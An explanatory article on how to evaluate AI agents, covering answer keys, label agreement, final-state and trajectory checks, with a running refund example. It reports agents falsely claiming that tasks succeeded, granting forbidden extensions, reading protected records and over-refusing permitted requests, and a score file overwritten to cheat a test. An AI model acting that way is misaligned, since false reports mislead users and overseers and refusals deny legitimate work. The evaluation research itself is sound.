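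Testers can check each part of the answer key by scripting runs that are deliberately wrong. Zhu and colleagues wrote 147 such runs, four to ten for each kind of task, and each had to fail only the check it targeted. One run applies an outdated 30-day return window after the shop has corrected it to 45 days, which changes the decision on one of the five items. For the key above, a tester would script runs that refund $102, issue the refund twice, skip the identity check, cancel the second order, or refund correctly but tell the customer it was store credit. If the run that skips the identity check passes, the key isn't testing that rule.

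Answer keys can also reject valid solutions, and scripted mistakes won't reveal that. To check for this, four reviewers wrote alternative valid solutions to Zhu and colleagues' tasks. They also looked for shortcuts that would pass without completing the task. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) checks transcripts of trial runs by several agents for both problems. Its developers redesign a task if an agent found a shortcut, such as an accessible scoring script, or if more than one answer was reasonable.

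After testing 15 models, Zhu and colleagues checked their scoring again. An AI coding assistant wrote a second set of scoring programs from the task descriptions, without reading the original scoring code. Across 1,080 episodes, the two sets always agreed on whether the agent had reached the goal. They disagreed on 12 verdicts about rules or reports. In nine of these, the assistant had misread the description when writing the new program. In the other three, the original program was too lenient, for example accepting a report that described a cheaper quote as the more expensive one. The comparison could miss errors common to both sets, because the same assistant had helped write the original programs.

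Even a good answer key goes out of date when the rules behind it change. If a shop extends its refund period, for example, every key that depends on the old period has to change on the same day. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that developers replay a sample of tasks before release and keep the versions of tasks, software and keys together.

### Labels from experts

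No program can decide whether an agent was right to suspect fraud, or whether its explanation would mislead a customer, so testers ask people who know the work to judge. The wording of the question affects the quality of their labels. Suppose an agent paid the right refund without an identity check, and the form asks only whether the agent did well. One annotator may pass it for the refund and another may fail it for the missing check, even though they agree on the facts. Testers can avoid this by asking separately whether a refund was due, whether the agent followed the identity rule, and whether everything it told the customer was true.

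The annotators should work independently and without seeing the model's name or the result of any automatic check. They should also decide what the agent ought to do before they learn how the case ended, since the students in Baron and Hershey's experiment rated the same decision to operate lower when the patient died. When two annotators disagree, a third person reads the episode and both explanations, then decides. If the disagreement comes from an unclear policy, rewriting the policy is better than settling the one case by majority vote.

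Testers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave out the same labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two annotators decide whether an agent followed the policy in 100 episodes:

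| | B: followed | B: broke |
|---|---|---|
| **A: followed** | 85 | 5 |
| **A: broke** | 5 | 5 |

A and B agree on 90 of the 100 episodes, so p_o = 0.90. Each chose "followed" 90 times, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because B confirmed only five of the ten violations A found.

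Kappa also depends heavily on how common each label is. If the four cells were 45, 5, 5 and 45, the annotators would still agree on 90 episodes, but kappa would be 0.80. Some testers therefore add Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.88 for the table above. Because the same labels can look mediocre by one statistic and excellent by the other, readers are best served by seeing the table itself. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of whether agents respect permissions in company systems, released 30 tasks for expert review with a script that computes both statistics and the plain percentage of agreement.

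High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, but it helps if the annotators make their mistakes independently. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)*, a method from physiology, gives the calculation for two sources that each err with probability ε. When they agree, the chance that both are wrong is

ε² / ((1 − ε)² + ε²)

If two annotators each err independently on 15% of yes-or-no cases (ε = 15%), they will agree on 74.5% of cases, and about 3% of those agreed answers will be wrong. The adjudicator decides the rest. But if the same manager taught both annotators that the 30 days run from the order date, they will agree on the wrong answer every time, and neither kappa nor this calculation will show it.

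### Past decisions as a key

A business that has handled refunds for years has thousands of decisions on file. Using them as an answer key costs almost nothing, and the cases are real, but this method can go wrong in three ways.

When past human decisions are used as the right answers, some of those answers may be wrong. In a 2017 study of bail hearings, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and their co-authors trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide, and concluded that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal. An agent scored against such decisions gains points for repeating the mistakes and loses points for avoiding them. For example, if a clerk wrongly counted the refund period from the order date all last spring, the decisions from those months would be bad labels.

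The files may also be unrepresentative. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* describes a large bank that received 95,041 loan restructuring requests in March 2016. The bank's algorithm processed 64,950 of them automatically because their risks were fairly straightforward. An answer key that used only the credit officers' decisions would contain almost none of the simple cases.

Finally, a business often sees how a case turned out only if it said yes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge released them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives other examples, including loans, job applications, university admissions, and diagnoses that doctors can confirm only in patients they chose to test.

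Anyone can compute the right decision under the 30-day rule from the dates. The right decision is harder to establish when it depends on a fact that emerges later. Suppose the shop pays refunds before the goods come back, and staff refuse requests that look fraudulent. The returned box eventually shows whether a customer was honest, but customers who were refused a refund don't send one, so staff don't get this evidence for the requests they refused.

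D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a small lender. If the AI system would have refused a loan that a human approved, the repayment record shows whether the approval was right. If the system would have approved a loan that a human refused, there is no repayment record. The data can therefore show what would happen if the system were stricter than the staff, but not if it were more generous.

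How much this matters depends on the number of such cases. Of 1,000 refund requests, say staff refused 200, and the agent would have paid 50 of those. If all 50 customers were honest, staff made 50 mistakes that the agent would have avoided. If all were fraudsters, the agent would have made 50 mistakes that staff avoided. The true difference between them could lie anywhere in a range of 100 mistakes, or 10 percentage points. D’Amour gives the general formula for the width of this range:

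width = (1 + ℓ) × P(humans refuse and the AI system accepts)

Here ℓ is the harm from a wrong refusal relative to the harm from a wrong approval. If both errors are equally harmful, the refund case gives 2 × 5% = 10%.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that training or testing only on the approved cases estimates how often customers are honest among those whom staff already trusted, rather than among all customers. An analyst also can't safely fill in the missing outcomes from similar approved cases, because the person who decided may have known something that isn't in the file, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes. For example, a clerk may have refused a customer after an odd phone call without writing down why.

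Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a remedy called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. The analyst starts with the cases handled by the most lenient decision-maker, because most of their outcomes are known. The algorithm then rejects more of these cases until it accepts as few as a stricter decision-maker does, and the analyst compares how many of the cases each accepted went badly. The comparison is fair only if lenient and strict decision-makers receive similar cases.

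Another remedy is to treat unanimous human decisions as labels when the outcome is missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a version of this method in simulations that varied how much the experts shared a bias. The method did better than the alternatives in every simulation except the one designed to make it fail. It has the same weakness as kappa, because people who share a bias agree on their mistakes.

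In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly choosing the bail hearings in which the judge saw a risk-scoring system's recommendation. Judges made all the decisions, so nobody had to rely on the system. The random choice let the researchers measure how much the recommendations changed the judges' error rate, and they found no significant improvement.

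The system on its own was harder to assess. In 89 of 943 hearings where the judge didn't see the system's recommendation, the judge demanded cash bail and the system would not have. Nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released without bail, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for the system's error rate relative to the judges'. The range was still narrow enough to show that the system alone predicted missed court dates and new violent crime worse than the judges did.

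A shop can pay a random sample of the small refunds that staff would have refused, then check what customers send back. A similar experiment would be much harder to justify in a court.

### Confirmed findings from past incidents

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, builds its answer keys from past cases in which someone eventually found out what had happened. Its agent, Bits Investigation, looks for the causes of outages. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton writes that each test case pairs the confirmed root cause with a snapshot of the signals available when the problem occurred. The agent is given only the snapshot.

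At first, engineers labelled Datadog's own alerts by hand, and an earlier Datadog post describes work across hundreds of its teams to collect and label real incidents. This took too many hours, so the company began turning customers' feedback on the agent's investigations into labels and had the agent draft the full causal explanation for a person to check. The time needed to validate a label fell by more than 95% in a week.

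Barton reports that the quality of the root causes in the generated labels rose by roughly 30%. He says the better ones could survive a "5 Whys" analysis in a postmortem, the written review that follows an outage. In this analysis, engineers keep asking why until they get past the immediate fault. For example, a thorough label might go beyond "The server ran out of memory" and add that a new release stored every request in memory and that nobody had set a limit.

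The longer labels let Datadog grade the investigation as well as its conclusion. An evaluator can only mark the answer right or wrong if the label is just "out of memory", but with the whole chain it can also measure how close the agent came, whether it investigated deeply enough and whether it found useful evidence along the way. An agent that traced the fault to the new release but did not notice the missing limit would get credit for most of the work.

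The snapshots mattered as much as the labels. The first ones contained little beyond the signals connected to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. Datadog added signals from unrelated but plausible components, such as those from the same team or with a similar name. It had to discard many old labels because the data behind them had expired. The number of labels fell by 35% and the pass rate by roughly 11%, but Barton writes that the results then predicted the agent's performance in production.

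Datadog is describing its own product, and its method has an obvious weakness, because the agent helps write the answers that testers grade it against. If the agent habitually blames the wrong component, it may make the same mistake in both the answers and the test. Datadog compared the agent's labels with human judgements and sends labels with low confidence scores to a reviewer, but that review can miss wrong labels with high scores. Customers' feedback offers more protection because it comes from people who had to fix the outage.

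### When there is no single right answer

Many requests have several good answers. In the conference trip, Zhu and colleagues' key accepts every combination of train and hotel that arrives in time, respects the travel rules and stays within a budget of 290. In another of their tasks, the agent must buy a compatible monitor, stand and docking station at the lowest total price. The scoring program searches every possible combination for the lowest price and accepts all those that match it.

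For other requests, nobody can list the good answers. Suppose a parcel arrives nine days late and the policy allows "a reasonable credit". Experts may disagree over whether $10 or $15 is right, but they can still write a partial answer key: the credit must be more than zero, less than the price of the order, and go to the right customer. Evaluators can use this key to reject a credit of $1,000, but not to choose between $10 and $15.

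A metamorphic test can catch more. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the decision changes as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines the underlying rule, a metamorphic relation, as a property that connects several inputs with their outputs. In the late parcel example, a customer with a different name should get the same credit, and a customer who waited longer shouldn't get less. Neither test requires anyone to know the right amount, so testers can use large amounts of unlabelled data. *LLMORPH* (2026), a tool that automates such tests for language models, does this. For agents, the relations can also cover the conversation, the agent's actions and the state of the system, according to the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026).

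The refund case offers plenty of relations. Each row changes one thing in the request on day 29:

| Change | What should happen to the decision |
|---|---|
| Delivery date moves from 6 March to 1 March | It flips to a refusal, because the request now comes on day 34 |
| Customer's name changes | Nothing |
| Order date moves from 1 March to 6 March | Nothing, because the delivery date stays the same |
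| Price changes from $120 to $80 | The agent still pays, but $80 |
| Customer words the request differently | Nothing |

Changing the order date reveals an agent that counts from the wrong day. Such an agent refuses the original request, made 34 days after the order, but pays when the order date is changed to 6 March.

Tests that expect no change can't show on their own that an agent decides correctly, since an agent that refuses everybody passes them all. Even when a decision changes as it should, that proves little about whether the agent applies the exact rule. An agent that mistakenly allows 33 days instead of 30 still correctly pays when delivery was on 6 March and refuses when it was on 1 March. To catch the error, the tester has to move the delivery date from 5 March to 4 March, which takes the request from day 30 to day 31. Agents also vary from one run to the next, so if a decision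 changes once when the tester changes the customer's name, the name may not be the cause.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied such changes to 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The changes included synonyms, other date formats, irrelevant details and corrections halfway through. The test compared final states rather than wording. Agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of episodes with the original requests and 88.1% with the more heavily altered ones. The difference is only 14 episodes out of 160, on 20 tasks and with a model that is now old, but it still shows that a score on neatly worded requests can overstate how well an agent would do with real customers.

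Zhao and Lin built their whole benchmark from pairs of cases that require opposite decisions. In one example, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The request is the same in both versions, but in one the company's records show that the recipient failed verification. The agent passes the pair only if it completes the permitted payment and does nothing forbidden in the other version. An agent that always refuses or always pays fails every pair, and one that decided by coin toss would pass a quarter of them.

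GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 11 model configurations in November 2026, passing 59.8% of pairs. Gemini 4 Neon passed 59.3%, but the two failed for opposite reasons. GPT-6.2 Astra refused or put off 31.8% of the permitted requests. Gemini 4 Neon completed 91.7% of the permitted requests and never carried out a forbidden action, but in 34.3% of the forbidden cases it opened a protected record before checking whether it was allowed to. Without the penalty for those reads, it would have passed 92.7% of pairs.

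These scores probably understate how well current models tell the two versions apart, because Zhao and Lin chose some of the tasks after seeing how models did on them. They also wrote a separate set of tasks before testing any model on it. All four models they tested passed every pair on the 12 tasks in that set without restrictions on reading.

### Generating tasks and keys automatically

All this work takes a lot of effort, and Liang and colleagues' STAGE-Claw is an attempt to automate most of it. The researchers supplied 40 short descriptions of everyday scenarios, such as planning which conferences to attend. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each one into a detailed task, writing the request, instructions for setting up the computer, a hidden answer key and a program to check the result. The tasks use real calendar, email, notes and reminder applications.

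A second AI agent then checked whether all the parts were present, whether two fresh set-ups produced the same starting state, whether a program could score the result objectively, and whether the task was hard enough. It returned failed tasks with a diagnosis, and the average task needed 2.67 repairs. Three human annotators reviewed the 46 tasks that passed and rejected six, or 13%. An accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build.

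The agent that checks the tasks doesn't attempt them, so the procedure includes no successful run to show that a task can be completed. An impossible task might therefore remain until a human noticed the fault. The comparison of set-ups can also miss differences, because the example commands for notes and reminders read only their titles. Two starting states could look identical even if the text in their notes differed.

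Liang and colleagues tested 11 models from the first half of 2026, with reasoning switched off where possible. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 77.1 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 69.4 and GPT-5.5 with 69.2. Sonnet 4.6 wrote the tasks, which may have helped it. Most models ran each task once, so small differences between them mean little.

In 95.4% of failed runs, the agent left out a change to an application, made it incompletely or put it in the wrong place. One agent, based on Qwen3.5-Plus, wrote a good briefing on a company's competitors and avoided most of the traps in the data. But it saved the follow-up meetings as a calendar file and the notes as a text file, instead of adding them to the calendar and the notes application.

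Liang and colleagues also ran a version of the tasks in which agents only had to describe their changes in text. Qwen3.5-Plus scored 4.8 points higher on this version and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9. These gains don't reflect better work, since an agent that only describes its changes can't fail to save them.

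## Can the records an agent leaves behind show whether it was right?

The records an agent leaves behind show what it changed, which is usually what matters most to the customer. If a shop's database contains one new refund of $120 to the original card, the customer gets the money even if the conversation was clumsy. Comparing the records with an answer key after the agent stops is called final-state checking. It catches many errors that a reader of the conversation would miss, but it misses some bad decisions because the records they leave match the answer key.

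### How the check works

For the refund case, a final-state check has four steps.

1. The evaluator loads the starting records into a fresh copy of the shop's system. Every attempt needs its own copy. If a second attempt ran on the records left by the first, the agent would find that the shop had already paid, rightly refuse to pay again, and fail.
2. The agent talks to a simulated customer, usually another language model, and calls tools that change the copy.
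3. When the agent stops, the evaluator reads the records straight from the database and ignores the agent's own account of what it did.
4. A program compares the records with the answer key and returns a pass or a fail, whatever route the agent took.

### Comparing everything or only chosen fields

A program can compare the whole database at once by using a hash, a short string computed from the data that works like a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one. If *h* is the hash function, the agent passes when

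h(final records) = h(expected records)

The table compares this method with a single assertion, that refunds on the order total $120, for a request on day 29.

| What the agent does | Hash | Assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds $120 to the original card | Pass | Pass |
| Says it has paid but never orders the refund | Fail | Fail |
| Refunds $120 and leaves a harmless note on the order | Fail (wrong) | Pass |
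| Refunds $120 and cancels the customer's other order | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| Refunds $120 as store credit | Fail | Pass (wrong) |
| Refunds $120 without checking who is asking | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |
| Refunds $120 but calls it an exception to the rules | Pass (wrong) | Pass (wrong) |

More assertions would catch the store credit and the cancelled order. To stop a hash check from failing a run over harmless differences, the tester has to leave free text such as notes out of the hash and fix the system's clock so that timestamps match. Neither method can help with the last two rows, because their records are identical to those of a correct refund.

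Assertions suit tasks with many acceptable outcomes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on technical support for mobile phones. The simulated customer also has tools and can, for example, turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. Each task combines functions that create a fault, functions that repair it, and assertions about the result, such as that the phone's service is connected. The phone's other settings can differ as long as the fault is gone. But an agent that needlessly turned on roaming while fixing the connection would pass unless an assertion covered roaming.

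### From matching calls to checking records

Early tests of tool use mostly checked the calls themselves. A program compared the model's call with the expected function name and arguments, or ran the call to see whether it worked. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard still does this for single-turn requests, according to the documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks.

Matching calls works less well for a whole conversation, because an agent can handle it in many valid ways. Two benchmarks from 2024 check final records instead. τ-bench, from the customer-service AI company Sierra, compares the final database of a simulated airline or online shop with the expected one. AppWorld tests agents that write code to operate simulated apps. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) notes that AppWorld's tests accept alternative solutions and detect unwanted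 changes elsewhere. The third version of the Berkeley leaderboard also checks the state of the system after each turn of a longer conversation.

τ-bench has since gone through two major revisions. Sierra announced τ²-bench, which added the phone-support tasks, in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. The latest version adds the bank tasks that Shi and colleagues used, as well as spoken conversations. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* also describes corrections to the older airline, shop and phone tasks, many of them prompted by outside audits that had found wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions. A cleaned-up version of the original airline test in Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Some of the rejected answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy said it couldn't cancel. Scores on the original airline tasks are therefore a poor basis for comparing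 models.

The basic method is still in use after these corrections. In the benchmark *When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026), agents build an on-screen form for the user to fill in, then act on the answers. The benchmark scores them by whether the final database exactly matches the expected one.

### ThinkingBox

Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Li and colleagues describe in unusual detail, is a system for running such tests. Its benchmark has 507 tasks at five invented companies: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The average task needs 4.4 actions at the shop and 8.8 at the hotel chain. The agents follow company policies of about 900 to 3,700 words. The researchers based the tasks on confidential support cases but invented all the people and records.

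Every attempt starts with the same records and its own new tool servers, even when many attempts run at once. Three reserved functions load the records, collect the results and shut the servers down. The agent never sees these functions, so it can change records only through the task's tools.

The customer's first message is fixed. GPT-5.4-mini then plays the customer, using private notes that contain the remaining facts. Its instructions are to answer only what the agent asks and to say "I don't know" when the notes don't contain the answer.

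The simulated customer sometimes invents things anyway. Li and colleagues had two AI judges check 19,390 of its replies, and the judges flagged 6.3% for unsupported claims or contradictions. The real rate may be lower, because human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of 60 flagged replies but agreed with the judges on all 60 unflagged replies they checked. These errors still matter because an invented approval or order number could change what the agent should do.

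At the end of an attempt, a program compares the hash of the database with the expected hash. If they differ, it lists the fields that don't match, since a hash alone doesn't show what went wrong. In 30 of the tasks, an AI judge also answers a yes-or-no question about the agent's final message. The verdict is the product of all the checks:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each check *c* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single failure makes the whole product 0.

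Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* illustrates the method with a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and a support ticket is open. If the agent asks, the guest gives the booking reference and says the room should be away from lifts and ice machines. The agent should add this preference to the booking and mark the ticket as solved.

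In the failure Microsoft describes, the agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and tells the guest it has added the request. But the list of special requests is still empty, and the guest finds this out at check-in. Someone who read only the agent's final message might well pass the attempt, whereas the hash comparison fails it.

The AI judge only has to decide whether the agent said that the preference was subject to availability. The agent could say this in many ways, so a search for fixed wording would reject good answers. The judge isn't asked whether the agent handled the request well, so a confident tone is unlikely to influence the verdict. If the booking is wrong, the attempt fails even if the judge answers "yes".

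Li and colleagues also publish an attempt at the quiet-room task that GPT-5.4 passed. The agent added "quiet room" to the booking and wrote a long summary in the ticket in its own words, so the comparison evidently doesn't require the summary to match a fixed text. But Microsoft's post also shows an assertion that checks the booking for the exact words "Quiet room away from elevators and ice machines". GPT-5.4's attempt would have failed that assertion, even though the guest in that conversation never mentioned elevators or ice machines.

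The hash works well in ThinkingBox partly because ThinkingBox includes only tasks with a single correct final state. It leaves out cases with several defensible outcomes, so we can infer little from the results about how agents handle a request such as "a reasonable credit" for a late parcel.

Claude Opus 5 scored highest of the models tested, passing 66.5% of attempts, but the share of tasks it passed on every attempt was much lower. GPT-5.4 passed 65.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these scores don't cover the newest models. Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failed attempts.

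### Why the attempts failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four categories using the messages, tool calls and results.

| Main sign of failure | Average share of failures, 14 models (%) |
|---|---|
| The agent did not recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup | 79.9 |
| The agent changed the records, but wrongly | 10.3 |
| The agent gave an incomplete or contradictory final response | 7.0 |
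| The agent never made a required change | 2.9 |

These are the paper's figures. Microsoft's blog post gives slightly different ones for a set of 12 models: 77.5%, 12.1%, 7.9% and 2.5%, in the same order.

The tool-problem category is so large partly because the sorting program checks for tool problems first and puts each failure in the first category that fits. If an agent fails to recover from a tool error and then changes the wrong booking, the failure counts only as a tool problem. A separate analysis of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models suggests that damage to records is much more common than the 10.3% implies. In 43.3% of those attempts, the final records contained additions that should not have been there.

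Many of the wrong changes happened at the insurer, where they made up 29.9% of failures. In one case, a customer asked for more time to pay a $210 bill. She had already received two extensions in 12 months, the most the policy allowed. The agent looked up this number, granted a third extension and told her that she now had three. Every tool call worked and the agent reported its action truthfully, but the extension was a forbidden write.

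Final records can also reveal an omission that the customer cannot notice. At the online shop, a customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and described its status correctly, and the customer replied that this solved the problem. But the policy also required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, and the agent left it open.

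### When the agent says the job is done

The quiet-room failure is a false success, in which the agent says it has done the job but the records show it hasn't. An agent can also claim success after trying and failing. At the bank's help desk, an employee asked for permission to edit data in an internal system that he could only read. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because he already had read access. The agent should have removed the old permission before granting the new one. Instead, it told him it had updated his access.

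The final-state check failed this attempt, but it would also have failed an agent that admitted the change hadn't gone through. The employee would much rather have the honest agent, because he could then ask someone else for help. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to compare the records with what the agent said.

A normal ending is poor evidence that an agent succeeded. In the analysis of 79,853 failed attempts, 84.9% ended with a closing message that asked no questions, and 80.9% had both such a message and at least one call to a tool that changes records. Not all of these were false successes, since a closing message can explain that something went wrong.

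*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026) measured the agents' claims more directly, in software development. The study gave nine models 69 projects, each with 5 to 15 steps. Each step was a substantial request, such as updating a program to a new version of a programming language, and started from the code the agent had left after the previous step. A separate program tested the result, and the agent had to pass every check to pass the step, so a failed step could still contain a lot of good work.

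The researchers then labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports from the agents. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported the step as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, it named specific problems but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents blamed the time limit in only 3% of failed steps, and the remaining 19% ended without a final report.

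By these figures, an agent's report of success is only weak evidence that a step passed. Out of 100 steps, about 65 fail and 35 pass. Agents report 52% of the failures (about 34 steps) and 73% of the passes (about 26 steps) as complete without naming a problem. Of those 60 clean reports, 34 are wrong, or 57%, so a clean report should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of failure only from 65% to 57%.

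The reports are more useful from some models than from others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of all steps, but only 26% of those it reported as complete without a problem. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 86% and 82%.

Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. But an agent that misunderstands the requirements can write tests based on the same misunderstanding, so passing them doesn't show that the work is correct. In the refund case, an agent that counts from the order date could do the same when it checks its work. Many of the false reports are therefore probably mistakes rather than deception. Some agents, however, had evidence that something was wrong. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw an invalid value where the documentation called for zero, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

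The final records are good evidence only if the agent can't tamper with the check. While developing their tests, Zeng and colleagues tried to cheat them. In one attack, a background program overwrote the file containing the score, and the step passed. They fixed this by sending the score through a channel the agent can't write to.

### What the records can't show

Other broken rules, like the skipped identity check, leave no trace in the final records. Reading a file usually changes nothing, so the records can't show that an agent opened a protected one, as some models did in Zhao and Lin's test. An agent might also cancel the customer's second order by mistake and then restore it.

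A shop can make some of these errors visible by recording more. If its system stores the time of every identity check, an assertion can check that one happened before each refund. This works only when the system can record whether a rule was followed, so it wouldn't help with a rule against pressing customers to accept store credit, for example.

Final records also don't show whether the agent misled the user. In 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, an agent with the right final records passes no matter what it tells the user. Li and colleagues accepted this because using an AI judge for every task would have made the verdicts less consistent. τ-bench can check what the agent communicates, but *A Matter of TASTE* notes that most τ-bench tasks don't count this check in the main score.

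The records are least informative when the agent shouldn't change anything, because a correct refusal leaves the same records as a crash. Barres and colleagues avoid this problem in their phone tasks by confirming that the fault remains until every repair step is complete. ThinkingBox's reviewers have to make sure that an agent fails if it does nothing.

A shop could have its agent record a reason for every refusal. Suppose the carrier delivered on 4 March and the customer asks for a refund on 4 April. An agent that counts from the delivery date gets 31 days and refuses, while one that wrongly counts from the order date, 1 March, gets 34 days and also refuses. The payment records are identical, but the number of days in the recorded reason shows which agent applied the rule correctly.

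## When does the path to the result matter?

Unlike the final records, the trajectory can show whether an agent checked who was asking before it refunded $120. But an agent can handle a refund correctly in many ways, so an evaluator who reads trajectories has to decide which differences matter.

### Comparing a run with a reference path

The simplest method is to write down one good sequence of tool calls and compare every run with it. LangChain's *trajectory evals* recommends this for well-defined workflows, where the developer knows which tools the agent should call and in what order. Suppose the shop keeps a support ticket for each request, and its reference path for the refund on day 29 has four calls: verify identity, get order, issue refund, close ticket.

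Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* and the toolkit Strands Agents both describe ways to score such a comparison. The usual measures are:

- **Exact match** is 1 if the run makes the same calls in the same order and no others, and 0 otherwise.
- **In-order match** is 1 if the run contains every reference call in the reference order. Extra calls are allowed.
- **Any-order match** is 1 if the run contains every reference call in any order. Extra calls are allowed here too.
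- **Precision** is the share of the run's calls that match a call in the reference.
- **Recall** is the share of the reference calls that the run made.

The table scores four runs. All of them leave the same final records, with one refund of $120 and a closed ticket.

| Run | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall | Follows the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra lookup: get order, verify, get order, refund, close | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | Yes |
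| No check: get order, refund, close | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | No |
| Late check: get order, refund, verify, close | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Order first: get order, verify, refund, close | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The extra-lookup run has a precision of 4/5 because each reference call can match only one call in the run. So an agent that harmlessly reads the order twice gets a lower precision than one that never checks the customer's identity. A cruder program that accepts any call whose name appears in the reference would give the extra-lookup run 5/5.

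The late-check run has perfect precision, recall and any-order match, although the agent sent the money before it knew who was asking. In-order match catches this mistake, but it also fails the order-first run, which the policy allows. The two runs have the same score on all five measures, so no weighting of the measures can separate them, although a shop would want to pass the order-first run and fail the late-check run.

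A tester could add more reference paths, but the list soon gets long. The agent may read the order before or after the identity check, search the policy, or look at the carrier's log. The tester also has to decide whether the arguments of each call must match. Ignoring them would let a refund of the wrong amount, such as $102, pass, but requiring an exact match would fail an agent that worded the ticket's closing note differently.

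### Checking rules instead of paths

The shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer before paying, but it doesn't specify when to read the order. The answer key also forbids paying twice. A program can check any trajectory for either violation, whatever else the agent did.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write such rules in a form of linear temporal logic, a notation for stating what must hold over a sequence of events. The operator G means "at every step from here on", and F means "at this step or a later one". For example, G(refund → F close) requires the agent to close the ticket after any refund. AgentLTL also has ready-made conditions for common cases:

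- Before(verify, refund) is true if the first identity check comes before the first refund call.
- CalledN(refund, 1, ≤) is true if the agent calls the refund tool at most once.

These conditions need careful handling. Before is false if either call is missing, so an agent that correctly refuses a refund on day 31 would break the rule. The tester can fix this by allowing runs without a refund:

¬Called(refund) ∨ Before(verify, refund)

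This says that the agent either never calls the refund tool or checks the customer first. But it would still accept an agent that ran the identity check, saw it fail and paid anyway. Agents do make this kind of mistake. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long sets of standing instructions, reports that they often carry out a required verification and then act against its result. A better rule uses the operator W, "weak until":

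(¬refund) W verified

Here "verified" becomes true only when an identity check succeeds. The agent may not call the refund tool until then, and a run with neither a refund nor a successful check still satisfies the rule. The rule against double refunds needs a similar correction, because CalledN also counts failed calls. An agent that retries after an error would break the rule even though the customer received the money only once. The tester should count successful refunds instead.

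AgentLTL combines the rules into a compliance score:

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

If the identity rule and the double-refund rule have equal weight, the late-check run scores 0.5. A graded score is useful for training a model, which is one of Elkoussy and Perez's purposes, but a shop shouldn't give half credit to an agent that pays someone before verifying their identity. The shop can instead treat any broken rule as a failure.

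A program can also enforce some rules while the agent is working. It can block a refund that the agent attempts before the identity check, because the agent couldn't undo that violation later. But it has to wait until the run ends before failing an agent for leaving the ticket open, because the agent might still close it.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure, such as loops and branches, that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic and had neutral names such as "tool_a". Average compliance ranged from 0.596 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.909 for Qwen3.5-397B, and every model did worst on the overall order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 on compliance but gave the right answer in only 43.3% of runs.

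These results don't measure how often agents break a sequence rule that matters. The program derived its rules from a single reference run of each task, and its check on the overall sequence is the in-order match described above. The tools changed no stored data, so some of the forbidden sequences may have been as harmless as reading the refund order before verifying the customer. A shop would do better to take its rules from the policy.

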